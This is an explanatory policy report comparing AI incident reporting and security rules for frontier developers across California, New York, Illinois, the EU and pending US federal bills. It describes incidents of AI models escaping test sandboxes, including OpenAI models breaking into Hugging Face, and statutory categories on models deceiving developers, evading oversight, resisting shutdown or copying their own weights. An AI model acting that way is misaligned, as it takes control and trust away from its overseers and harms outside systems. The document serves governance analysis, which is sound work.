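# Incident Reporting Rules and Security Requirements for AI Developers: How Each Works and When It Reduces Harm

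## Two kinds of rule and what they are meant to prevent

Governments use two kinds of legal rule to deal with security incidents at AI companies. Reporting rules require a company to tell a regulator, affected people or the public about an incident, while security rules require it to take protective measures before one happens. Both applied to hospitals and lenders long before modern AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois extended them to frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful general AI models.

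The three state laws define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. California's law, SB 53, counts later fine-tuning towards that total as well as the original training run (reproduced in the legislation archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The laws cover companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

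### A letter and a lock

A familiar reporting rule is the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Breach Notification Rule*. It requires a hospital that loses control of unencrypted patient records to write to every affected patient within 60 days of discovering the breach. The letter must describe what happened, what sort of information got out, what the hospital is doing about it and what patients can do to protect themselves. The letter arrives after the records have got out, so its value depends on what patients do next, such as checking for bills in their name that they do not recognise.

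A security rule requires protective measures. For example, the Safeguards Rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, covers mortgage brokers, tax preparers and other financial firms that no other financial regulator supervises. These firms must review who has access to customer information and whether those people still need it. They must encrypt the information or protect it by an approved equivalent. Anyone who logs in to it must normally give two proofs of identity, such as a password and a token. A firm that skips these measures breaks the rule even if no one ever tries to steal the information.

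Since May 2024 the Safeguards Rule has also required firms to notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering that someone has taken the unencrypted data of 500 or more consumers. A single regulation can therefore impose both kinds of duty, and the recent AI laws usually do.

### What a frontier developer has to protect

The asset that gets the most attention is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, called them an AI company's crown jewels, mainly because developing a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing, data and research. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who steals the weights avoids these costs, but still needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its basic design. RAND put the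 cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the thief may be able to work out the design from the weights. The developer can then neither monitor the copy nor restrict its use.

Nor can the developer get it back. RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. One thing does favour the defender: the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so a large copy leaving the building is easier to notice than a stolen password. (None of this applies to a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download. There is no point in guarding one copy of a public file.)

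Research know-how is harder to guard than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work to the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. They are found in code, documents, chat channels and researchers' heads, and an employee can reveal one in conversation. California's security provision doesn't cover them because it concerns only unreleased model weights.

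Developers also have models that the public cannot use yet. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that developers will probably be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models, and that these internal versions are often more capable than anything on sale and may run with fewer safeguards. Outsiders want them for their greater capability and weaker safeguards too. In April 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic was investigating a report that unauthorised people had accessed Mythos through a supplier's systems. Anthropic had given the model only to a small group of companies because of concern about what hackers might do with it.

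The computers on which developers test models can also be a source of harm. Testers normally measure hacking ability in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet connection, and may switch off the safeguards that block dangerous requests. If the isolation fails, a capable model with its safeguards off can reach other people's systems, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI models under test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and identified four cybersecurity tests in which a model had reached the open internet, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The same outside partner had built all four tests.

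User data is the most ordinary item on the list. People type medical worries, legal problems and company secrets into chatbots, and developers hold those conversations along with names and payment details. This puts an AI company in much the same position as a hospital or a bank, and older data breach laws already apply to many such cases.

### The course of an incident

Most incidents go through six stages: a weakness, a break-in or failure, detection, spread, harm, and lessons. A weakness might be a software flaw, a contractor with too much access, or a badly isolated test machine. A break-in needs an attacker, but a failure can happen without one, as when a model gets out of its sandbox on its own. Damage spreads when, for example, a thief passes on stolen weights or uses stolen data against another company. Lessons are the changes people make once they understand the cause.

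The reported route to Mythos had most of these links. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, hackers first used a compromised open-source tool to get into Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. They stole personal information about Mercor's recruits, which was already a harm. The stolen data also contained clues to how Anthropic names and stores its models. A small group, including a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors, used those clues to guess where Mythos was and gain access to it. The group then reportedly stuck to harmless requests, such as building websites, so that Anthropic would not notice.

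The links do not always come in this order. Harm often precedes detection, sometimes by months. Still, the order is good enough to show where each kind of rule can act.

| Link | What a security rule can do | What a reporting rule can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Make the company look for flaws and close them | Make the company fear exposure, so that it closes flaws unprompted |
| Break-in or failure | Block or contain it | Nothing directly |
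| Detection | Require logs and monitoring | Alert other companies to look for the same problem |
| Spread | Limit how far one stolen password reaches | Give affected people and companies time to protect themselves |
| Harm | Make stolen data useless, through encryption | Bring in police, regulators and other help |
| Lessons | Require an internal review afterwards | Give outsiders cases to compare |

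Security rules apply mainly to the first two rows, and reporting rules mainly from detection onwards. The US standards agency draws a similar line in its finalised guidance (NIST, 2025), which aims to reduce both the number of incidents and their impact. The guidance's life cycle treats protection as part of general preparation, outside the cycle of detecting, responding and recovering, and feeds lessons from each incident back into preparation. Very roughly, security rules aim to reduce the number of incidents, while reporting rules aim to reduce their impact.

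A reporting rule is weakest at detection. The deadline runs from discovery (60 days for the hospital, 30 for the mortgage broker, 15 for a frontier developer in California), so a company that never notices an incident never has to report it. Automated monitoring misses many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The paper adds that the signs of an incident are often spread across several organisations, such as the developer, its cloud provider and the companies that build products on its model, so no single one sees them all.

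Reporting can also reduce the weaknesses that lead to incidents. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) lists stronger safety practices at developers as one of three goals of reporting, along with wider awareness of risks and better visibility for government. A manager who knows that a regulator or a newspaper will learn of a breach has a reason to pay for better security now. How strong that reason is depends on who gets to read the report.

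A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. People can learn as much from a near miss as from a disaster, with far less harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Whether a law covers near misses depends on its trigger, the legal description of an event that a company must report. The trigger in the EU AI Act requires that harm has already happened. California's trigger mostly does too, with one exception for models that deceive their developer in certain ways.

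### Who reads the report

A report can go to a regulator, to the affected parties or to the public, and each can do something the others cannot. The HHS rule uses all three, depending on the size of the breach. The hospital must always send affected patients a letter. If a breach affects more than 500 residents of one state, the hospital must also tell prominent media there. It must report breaches that affect 500 people or more to the Secretary of Health and Human Services within 60 days, and smaller ones once a year.

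A regulator can compare cases across companies, demand more detail and change the rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, argues that such reporting narrows the gap between what industry and government know, and lets both coordinate their response. Reporting only helps if the recipient can act. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports sit inside a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting and loses most of the benefit. This risk is part of the appeal of a federal recipient. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would send developers' reports to the Secretary of Commerce.

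Affected parties can protect themselves if a warning reaches them early enough and contains useful information. In AI incidents, these parties are often other companies. For example, a flaw in shared software may expose a dozen developers, and a regulator that learns of it from one can warn the rest.

The public applies pressure and sometimes contributes expertise. After the Hugging Face breach, outside researchers and employees of rival companies analyzed the available facts in posts and blogs. Arnold and Llerena think this scrutiny will substantially improve further investigation.

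Companies write less in reports that will be made public, though. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary federal hub for reporting AI incidents, with confidentiality as the main incentive to take part. They argued that existing public databases draw mostly on media stories and so probably catch a small fraction of incidents, which makes them better for holding companies to account than for informing government.

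Rules differ on whether incident reports become public. The FTC tells firms that it may publish their reports. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. The exemption should make developers franker with the state, but it also gives them much less reason to fear bad publicity, so the pressure on them comes mainly from officials.

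### How strict a security rule can be

The mildest security rule requires a company only to publish its security practices. A stricter rule also requires the company to follow them. The strictest requires the company to meet a minimum standard set from outside.

A duty to publish security measures falls between a reporting rule and a security rule. Like a reporting rule, it requires disclosure, but the company must describe its security before any incident. Publishing does not fix any weakness by itself. A developer with poor security could comply by describing it accurately, and the rule would then rely on customers, journalists or investors to object.

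A duty to follow published practices lets a company set its own standards but forbids it from quietly falling below them. SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, including how they secure unreleased weights. An analysis for the California Assembly described the bill's disclosure duties as prescribing no particular standards. One worry is that a company's lawyers will prefer vague promises because they are hard to break. But a company that has made a specific promise now has a legal reason to keep funding it when budgets tighten.

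A minimum set by an outside body removes the company's choice, as the FTC's requirement for two proofs of identity does. The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in Congress, would bring this approach to AI. A new federal official would write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, and large developers would undergo an independent audit every year, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office.

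Minimum requirements go out of date, however. The Safeguards Rule took effect in 2003, and the FTC amended it in 2021 to keep pace with technology. NIST stopped trying to put detailed incident response instructions into a single fixed document because the details change too often. In AI, the assets and the attackers both change within months, so the need for frequent updates is a serious objection to writing specific measures into a statute. It is a weaker objection to letting a regulator update them. As a compromise, the FTC names a measure and accepts an equivalent if the firm's security head approves it in writing.

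A law's title doesn't reliably show which of these duties it contains. Policy writers usually separate safety, meaning the risks that powerful models pose, from security, meaning protection against intruders and misuse. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws that distinction and compares nine frameworks for governing frontier AI, including laws, bills and voluntary commitments. Eight of the nine include security measures, and many also require incident reports. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act have "safety" in their names, but each contains both a reporting rule and a security rule. So does California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has neither "safety" nor "security" in its name.

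## What incident reporting laws require of developers

New York and Illinois took most of their reporting rules from California, so the three state laws are nearly identical on many points. Each rule sets out which events developers must report, the deadline, what the report must contain, who receives it, how confidential it is and the penalty for violations. The definition of a reportable event matters most, because a short deadline achieves nothing if developers don't have to report the event.

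### Laws in force and bills pending

California's rule has applied since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

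In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a Code of Practice gives the details. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. A developer that declines, as Meta did, must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations is a tenth of the one in the state laws, so it covers more companies. The European Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026.

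No US federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, as Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) noted in September. Two quite different House bills would change that. The House referred the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477), sponsored only by Republican Nathaniel Moran, to its Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June 2026. Jay Obernolte, also a Republican, introduced the broader FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July. A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), also contains a reporting duty. None of the three has become law.

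| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code | FRONTIER Act (bill) | AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 | In force | Pending | Pending |
| Trigger | Injury, catastrophe, or a model deceiving its developer | Same as California | Same as California | Serious harm; the Code adds serious security breaches | Access to weights, loss of control, catastrophe or deception | Evasive behaviour, weight theft, dangerous capabilities, some near misses |
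| Clock | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 7 days from reasonable belief |
| Clock if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline | 24 hours | Faster, as the Commerce Secretary decides |
| Contents | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, link to internal use | Same as California | Same as California | Also root cause, chain of events and fixes | Date, reasons it qualifies, link to internal use, extra items by regulation | Description, discovery date, suspected cause, wider implications |
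| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | European AI Office | Commerce Department; state attorneys general who opt in | Commerce Department |
| Public access | None; yearly anonymised summary | None; yearly anonymised summary | None; yearly anonymised summary | Confidential | Restricted; yearly anonymised summary | None |
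| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per day | $2 million per day |
| Weights copied, nobody hurt | No report | No report | No report | Report in 5 days | Report in 72 hours | Report in 7 days |

### What counts as an incident

Developers in California, New York and Illinois must report "critical safety incidents", which the three laws define in almost the same words. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis lists four kinds:

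- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such deception do not count.

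A risk counts as "catastrophic" here only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

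Three of the four categories therefore require actual harm, which leads to some odd results. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and steals $900 million from a bank, and nobody is physically hurt. Because the loss of control caused no injury and the damage is below $1 billion, the developer has to report it only if the model also deceived the developer in the way the deception category describes. If the model had stolen nothing but its escape had broken one person's wrist, the developer would have to report it.

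California's bill was originally broader. The Assembly committee's analysis lists changes that lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns, including one that limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". That limit is reasonable in some ways. Companies face break-in attempts all the time, and a rule that covered every one would overwhelm a small state office with reports. Injury is also much easier to recognise than danger. But the limit means that reports arrive after a warning would have been most useful, particularly for stolen weights, which the developer cannot get back.

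New York narrowed its law in a similar way. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 required developers to report theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them even if no one was hurt, provided the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the 2026 amendments replaced its definition of a reportable incident with California's. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that, in the same negotiations, legislative leaders got a 72-hour reporting deadline instead of California's 15 days, which Hochul had proposed. This looks like a poor exchange, because the shorter deadline now applies to events so severe that the police, and probably the press, will often know about them already.

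The deception category requires no injury, and the developer judges whether the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase that the laws don't explain. The exception for tests covers evaluations designed to elicit deception, but it is harder to apply if a model falsifies its logs during a test of something else, such as its hacking ability. On a plain reading, the exception would not apply and the developer might have to report, though its lawyers could argue that deception is part of what any hacking test elicits.

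### How the federal bills widen the trigger

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the state laws' four categories but drops the requirement of death or injury from two of them. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights or any loss of control would count, even if no one was hurt, so these reports could give early warning of danger.

Without an injury requirement, vague terms also matter more. Neither the bill nor Illinois defines "loss of control", but in Illinois the injury requirement settles most cases. Under the bill, a developer would have to work out whether a model that ignores one instruction to stop is out of control. "Unauthorized access" is also vague and could cover an engineer who opens a folder without the right permission. Regulators could clarify such cases through guidance, but developers would probably over-report until they did.

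The AI Incident Reporting Act takes a different approach. It does not start from a computing threshold. The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and only those would have to report. The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives then lists several types of reportable activity:

- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or obtain access without permission;
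- theft of weights, unauthorised access to them, or an attempted theft that the developer reasonably thinks had a credible chance of success;
- signs that a model is trying to copy its own weights out without permission;
- capabilities that could materially help with cyberattacks on important systems or with weapons of mass destruction;
- evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up AI research in ways that could have serious security implications.

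The last two items are model capabilities rather than incidents, so a developer would have to report them even if no one had misused the model. This gives the government earlier notice than any other rule here, but it also makes reporting an event harder to distinguish from assessing a product. Leading models can already find and exploit software flaws, so the cyberattack item could cover most of them.

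The bill also has an explicit near-miss clause. It covers harm that was reasonably likely but was avoided only through luck or for other reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards, such as the user lacking the skill to carry it out. The clause does not apply if the safeguards stopped the harm. This keeps the number of reports down, but the government would hear little about safeguards that barely worked, and other developers could learn a lot from those cases.

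### Copied weights and no victim

Whether a developer must report an incident depends heavily on what triggers the duty to report. In a hypothetical case, an intruder steals an engineer's password and copies the complete weights of an unreleased frontier model. The developer discovers the theft on 1 March 2027. It finds no sign that anyone has run the copy, and nobody has been hurt.

In California, New York and Illinois, the developer has no duty to report the theft, because access to the weights has not led to injury or catastrophe and the model has not deceived anyone. The duty could arise later if someone's use of the stolen copy led to an injury. But the developer can't monitor that copy, so it may never connect the injury to the theft, and a state could miss both.

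A company that had signed the EU's Code of Practice would have five days to report a theft of its model weights. That is the Code's deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which Kodama and Chen note include weight theft. It is less clear whether a company that had not signed would have to report the theft. The AI Act itself requires reporting only when there is harm, so the company could argue that a theft that has not caused harm is not yet a serious incident.

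If the FRONTIER Act were law, the developer would have to report within 72 hours, by 4 March. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give it until 8 March if the Secretary of Commerce had designated the model. New York's original text would probably also have required a report, since the theft of an unreleased frontier model is fairly good evidence of increased risk.

Suppose the intruder reached the storage system but was cut off before copying anything. The AI Incident Reporting Act would still apply if the attempt had a credible prospect of success. The FRONTIER Act would apply if the intruder had "access" to the weights, but the bill does not make clear whether reaching the storage system counts.

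### When the clock starts

The starting point of a reporting deadline can matter more than its length. California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident. New York gives them 72 hours from determining that an incident has happened, or from learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act also use the reasonable belief test. Route Fifty's account of the New York negotiations describes California's law as requiring a report only when an incident has definitively taken place.

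If a developer's staff found strong evidence on 1 March that someone had used stolen weights to cause an injury, New York's clock would start that day and the report would be due on 4 March. If investigators confirmed this on 20 March, and California's clock starts only on confirmation, California's report would be due on 4 April. Under that reading, a slower investigation would give the company more time to report, which is a bad incentive.

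At 72 hours, however, a company often does not know what happened, and the people writing the report may be the ones who should be fixing the problem. All three state laws let the developer file an amended report when it learns more, but do not require it to. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require supplementary reports as material information becomes available, including information about the steps the developer was taking to reduce the risk.

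The three states also require developers to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If an escaped model is about to disable a hospital's equipment but no one has yet been harmed, the event may not meet that definition, in which case the 24-hour rule would not apply. Any sensible company would call the police anyway, but the laws do not clearly require it.

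The FRONTIER Act has a similar 24-hour rule, which would apply in the hospital case because the Act's definition includes loss of control without injury.

Europe's Code varies the deadline with the type of harm. According to Kodama and Chen, a signatory has two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Disruptions and breaches probably have shorter deadlines than deaths because they can still spread while officials wait, whereas working out whether a model contributed to a death takes time.

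### What a report has to contain

California's minimum for an incident report is four items. The reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, provides for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. New York lists the same four items. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* puts all four on the state's reporting form, but its clause on what a developer's disclosure must include names only the first three.

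A developer could meet all of these requirements in three sentences. For example: "On 3 March 2027 an intruder copied the weights of our unreleased model and used the copy to sabotage a chemical plant, injuring two workers. This qualifies because unauthorised access to model weights resulted in bodily injury. The incident was not associated with internal use of the model." An official who received this report would not know how the intruder got in, whether the weakness had been fixed, or whether other developers used the same software.

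Officials can call a developer to ask for more information. They may also be able to require more by regulation, but the states differ. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that New York's Department of Financial Services may write rules "as needed" to implement the state's law, while California's law gives its Office of Emergency Services no such broad power. The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security add required items by regulation.

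The EU's Code requires much more. Signatories must provide a root cause analysis and describe the chain of events, any patterns found in monitoring after release, and the corrective measures they have taken or recommend. They must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must keep the documentation for at least five years.

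Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, a report would have to describe the incident, give the date of discovery, and name any attacker, method of attack, weakness or failed safeguard that the developer knew of or suspected at the time. It would also have to cover any implications for national security or public safety. Of the American rules, this one would most help a regulator warn other companies, because the cause of an incident is the part they can use.

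Even without an incident, large frontier developers in all three states must send officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another agreed or reasonable schedule. This partly compensates for the narrow trigger for incident reports. A state may not hear about a near miss inside a company, but it should still get regular updates on how the company rates the risks of internal use. However, these updates come from the company itself and cover only the assessments it chose to make.

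### Who receives the report

In California and Illinois, developers report to the state's emergency management agency, and in Illinois they also report to the Attorney General. New York is setting up an office inside its Department of Financial Services, a department that Davis Wright Tremaine describes as a leader in cybersecurity regulation and enforcement for almost a decade. That experience and the power to write rules probably make New York's office the best equipped of the three to act on a report.

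California's Attorney General or Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of each report, within 48 hours if it concerned an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

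None of these American rules requires the developer to tell the victim. If a model broke into another company's servers, the developer would at most have to tell a state agency, and the agency would have no duty to tell the hacked company. Data breach laws may fill part of the gap when personal data is involved.

In all three states, members of the public may also file reports through the same channels. Officials must review developers' reports, but reviewing public reports is optional. Public reporting gives an outside researcher, or a company that notices an attack, a formal way to raise an incident that the developer has not reported.

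A developer might have to report the same incident to several governments. The state laws reduce this duplication with a safe harbour that lets officials designate a federal rule "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer that follows the designated rule also meets the state duty. New York still requires the developer to send the state a copy of the federal report, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Illinois will accept only a federal regime that includes independent audits.

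On those terms, the FRONTIER Act seems able to qualify in all three states, since it has a broader trigger, a 72-hour deadline and audits. The AI Incident Reporting Act would have trouble qualifying because its seven-day deadline is longer than New York's and Illinois's, and it has no audits. Federal agencies may also challenge the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that an executive order from President Trump directs them to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

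### Who can read it, and use it

New York and Illinois, like California, exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar yearly report to Congress and the President. These documents probably can't be very informative. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so even a short description of an incident that injured people would make its developer easy to identify, and officials will have to be vague to preserve anonymity. In Europe, Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to respect the confidentiality of what they receive.

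A company may worry less about the public than about the government using its report to sue it. This is a direct concern in Illinois, where the Attorney General both receives the reports and brings the lawsuits. The state laws have no general bar on using a report against the company that sent it.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would restrict the use of incident reports against the developers that file them. Nobody could demand a report or use it as evidence in any civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that filed it. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action against it. However, agencies could use a report to respond to or prevent a risk to national security or public safety, or to enforce the reporting duty itself. The developer would also remain liable for the underlying incident if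 someone could prove it from information obtained independently.

Limiting the use of reports in enforcement is a reasonable way to encourage frankness, since developers might otherwise have lawyers write reports that reveal as little as possible. The ban on using reports "to regulate" the developer is more worrying. Read literally, it could stop an agency that learns of a serious weakness from requiring the company to fix it, unless courts read the exception for responding to a risk broadly enough to cover such an order.

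### Penalties for not reporting

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, caps penalties at $1 million per violation and allows only the Attorney General to sue. The California bill originally set the cap at $10 million. New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's earlier plan allowed up to $30 million for repeat offences, according to a local news report cited in ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law*.

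These penalties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company of that size, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but these provisions set no fine for failing to do so. This leaves a gap, because a new company with billions in investment and few customers could train a frontier model and hold weights worth stealing.

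The federal bills would count each day of a continuing violation separately, so a developer that reported 30 days late could owe up to $30 million under the FRONTIER Act or $60 million under the AI Incident Reporting Act. The FRONTIER Act's penalty would apply to frontier developers of any size, and state attorneys general who had opted in to receive reports could also bring cases. In the EU, Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest companies, this is the heaviest penalty of any rule in force.

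A fine deters developers only if someone finds out about the missing report. Under the state laws, that person will often be an employee. All three laws protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities about a violation, though California's legislature removed protection for contractors before passing its bill. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give the Secretary of Commerce stronger tools, including subpoenas and the power to inspect a developer's records.

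### What California has received so far

California is the only state with a rule already in force, and it has published almost nothing about the results. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page has a secure portal for submitting incident reports and quarterly risk summaries, but does not give the number received. As of August 2026, Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* listed no reports for the year. The first annual summary is due from 1 January 2027.

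The law may produce few reports. At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local (2026). The Office of Emergency Services told the outlet that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that reviewed the bill, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Because the law covers such a narrow set of incidents, an outsider cannot tell whether a lack of reports means that companies are ignoring it or that no incident has qualified.

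In September, Governor Gavin Newsom moved to widen the reporting trigger by ordering state agencies to recommend ways to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The expert panel's recommendations, published on 18 November, include broadening incident reporting and shortening the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The broader trigger would change far more than the shorter deadline. From 7 December, California legislators can introduce bills to carry out the recommendations.

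## How reporting reduces harm, and what data breach laws have achieved

California has published no results from its reporting rule, so evidence on whether such rules work has to come from elsewhere. The best-measured case is US state laws that require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. California passed the first in 2002, and all 50 states had one by 2018. Because states adopted their laws in different years, researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. How far the results apply to AI depends on how reporting reduces harm, which it can do in different ways.

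### Response, learning and deterrence

Reports can reduce harm through response, learning and deterrence. Response means containing the incident and warning others at risk. A person who learns that a thief has their Social Security number can freeze their credit, which stops lenders from opening new accounts in their name. A developer that learns an intruder broke into another company through a supplier they share can cut its own connection to that supplier before the intruder uses it.

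Learning, which means fixing the same weakness elsewhere, is less urgent. A report that arrives six weeks late probably won't stop a thief, but it can still lead another developer to rebuild a badly isolated test machine.

Deterrence happens before any incident, when managers spend more on security because they fear exposure. In *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, the security expert Bruce Schneier explains why they need this incentive. When a company's data about its customers leaks, the customers suffer most of the harm, and they cannot see how good the company's security is. A duty to notify makes the company bear some of the loss, through bad publicity and the expense of contacting everyone affected.

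For a report to help, someone must detect the incident, recognise that the reporting rule covers it and write a useful account of it. The recipient must be able to act on the report, and must often pass the information on. The requirements for each step depend on how the report is meant to reduce harm.

| Step | Response | Learning | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Within hours or days | Eventually | Managers expect that someone will notice |
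| Recognition that the event qualifies | Before the investigation is over | At any time | Lawyers cannot easily define the event away |
| Useful report | Who is in danger and what they can do | The cause | Enough to show who was at fault |
| Recipient able to act | Staff on call | Staff who can compare cases | Power to fine, sue or publish |
| Onward sharing | To possible victims, quickly | To other companies | To customers, investors or the public |

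Response and learning work only if all five steps succeed. If each step had an 80% chance of success, and the chances were independent, only about a third of incidents would complete all five. Deterrence depends on what managers expect, so a rule could prevent breaches even if no company filed a report. Deterrence is hard to judge from outside because a lack of reports could mean that companies have become careful or that they are hiding incidents.

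### Where reporting fails

A company can only report incidents it knows about, so a reporting rule can discourage it from looking for them. By searching its transcripts, Anthropic found the four tests that had reached the open internet. A developer that kept no transcripts, or never searched them, would have had nothing to report and a cleaner record.

The same problem affects risk assessments. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company must report only what its own assessments turn up, and no law sets a minimum standard for those assessments, the company has a reason to skip them or do them badly.

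Once a company has detected an incident, someone has to decide whether it must be reported. High thresholds can prevent reporting, as the state laws' injury requirement shows. Arnold and Llerena add that the laws get the order of events wrong, because the conditions in the deception category are findings that an investigation might produce, and one purpose of a report is to let officials start investigating. All the conditions must also be met, so a company that doesn't want to report needs to dispute only one of them.

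Then the report may say too little. OpenAI voluntarily published a summary after its models broke into Hugging Face, but many commentators still could not tell how worried to be. Arnold and Llerena list some of what they needed to know, drawing partly on questions from the AI researcher Stephen Casper:

- how hard it was to escape from the sandbox, and whether OpenAI had set it up properly;
- what instructions and incentives the models had;
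- how long OpenAI took to notice the breach and then to alert Hugging Face;
- whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before.

The most important thing for other developers to learn is whether the sandbox was flimsy, in which case they should check their own, or good, in which case they may need a different kind. The short statement that the state laws require would not settle this.

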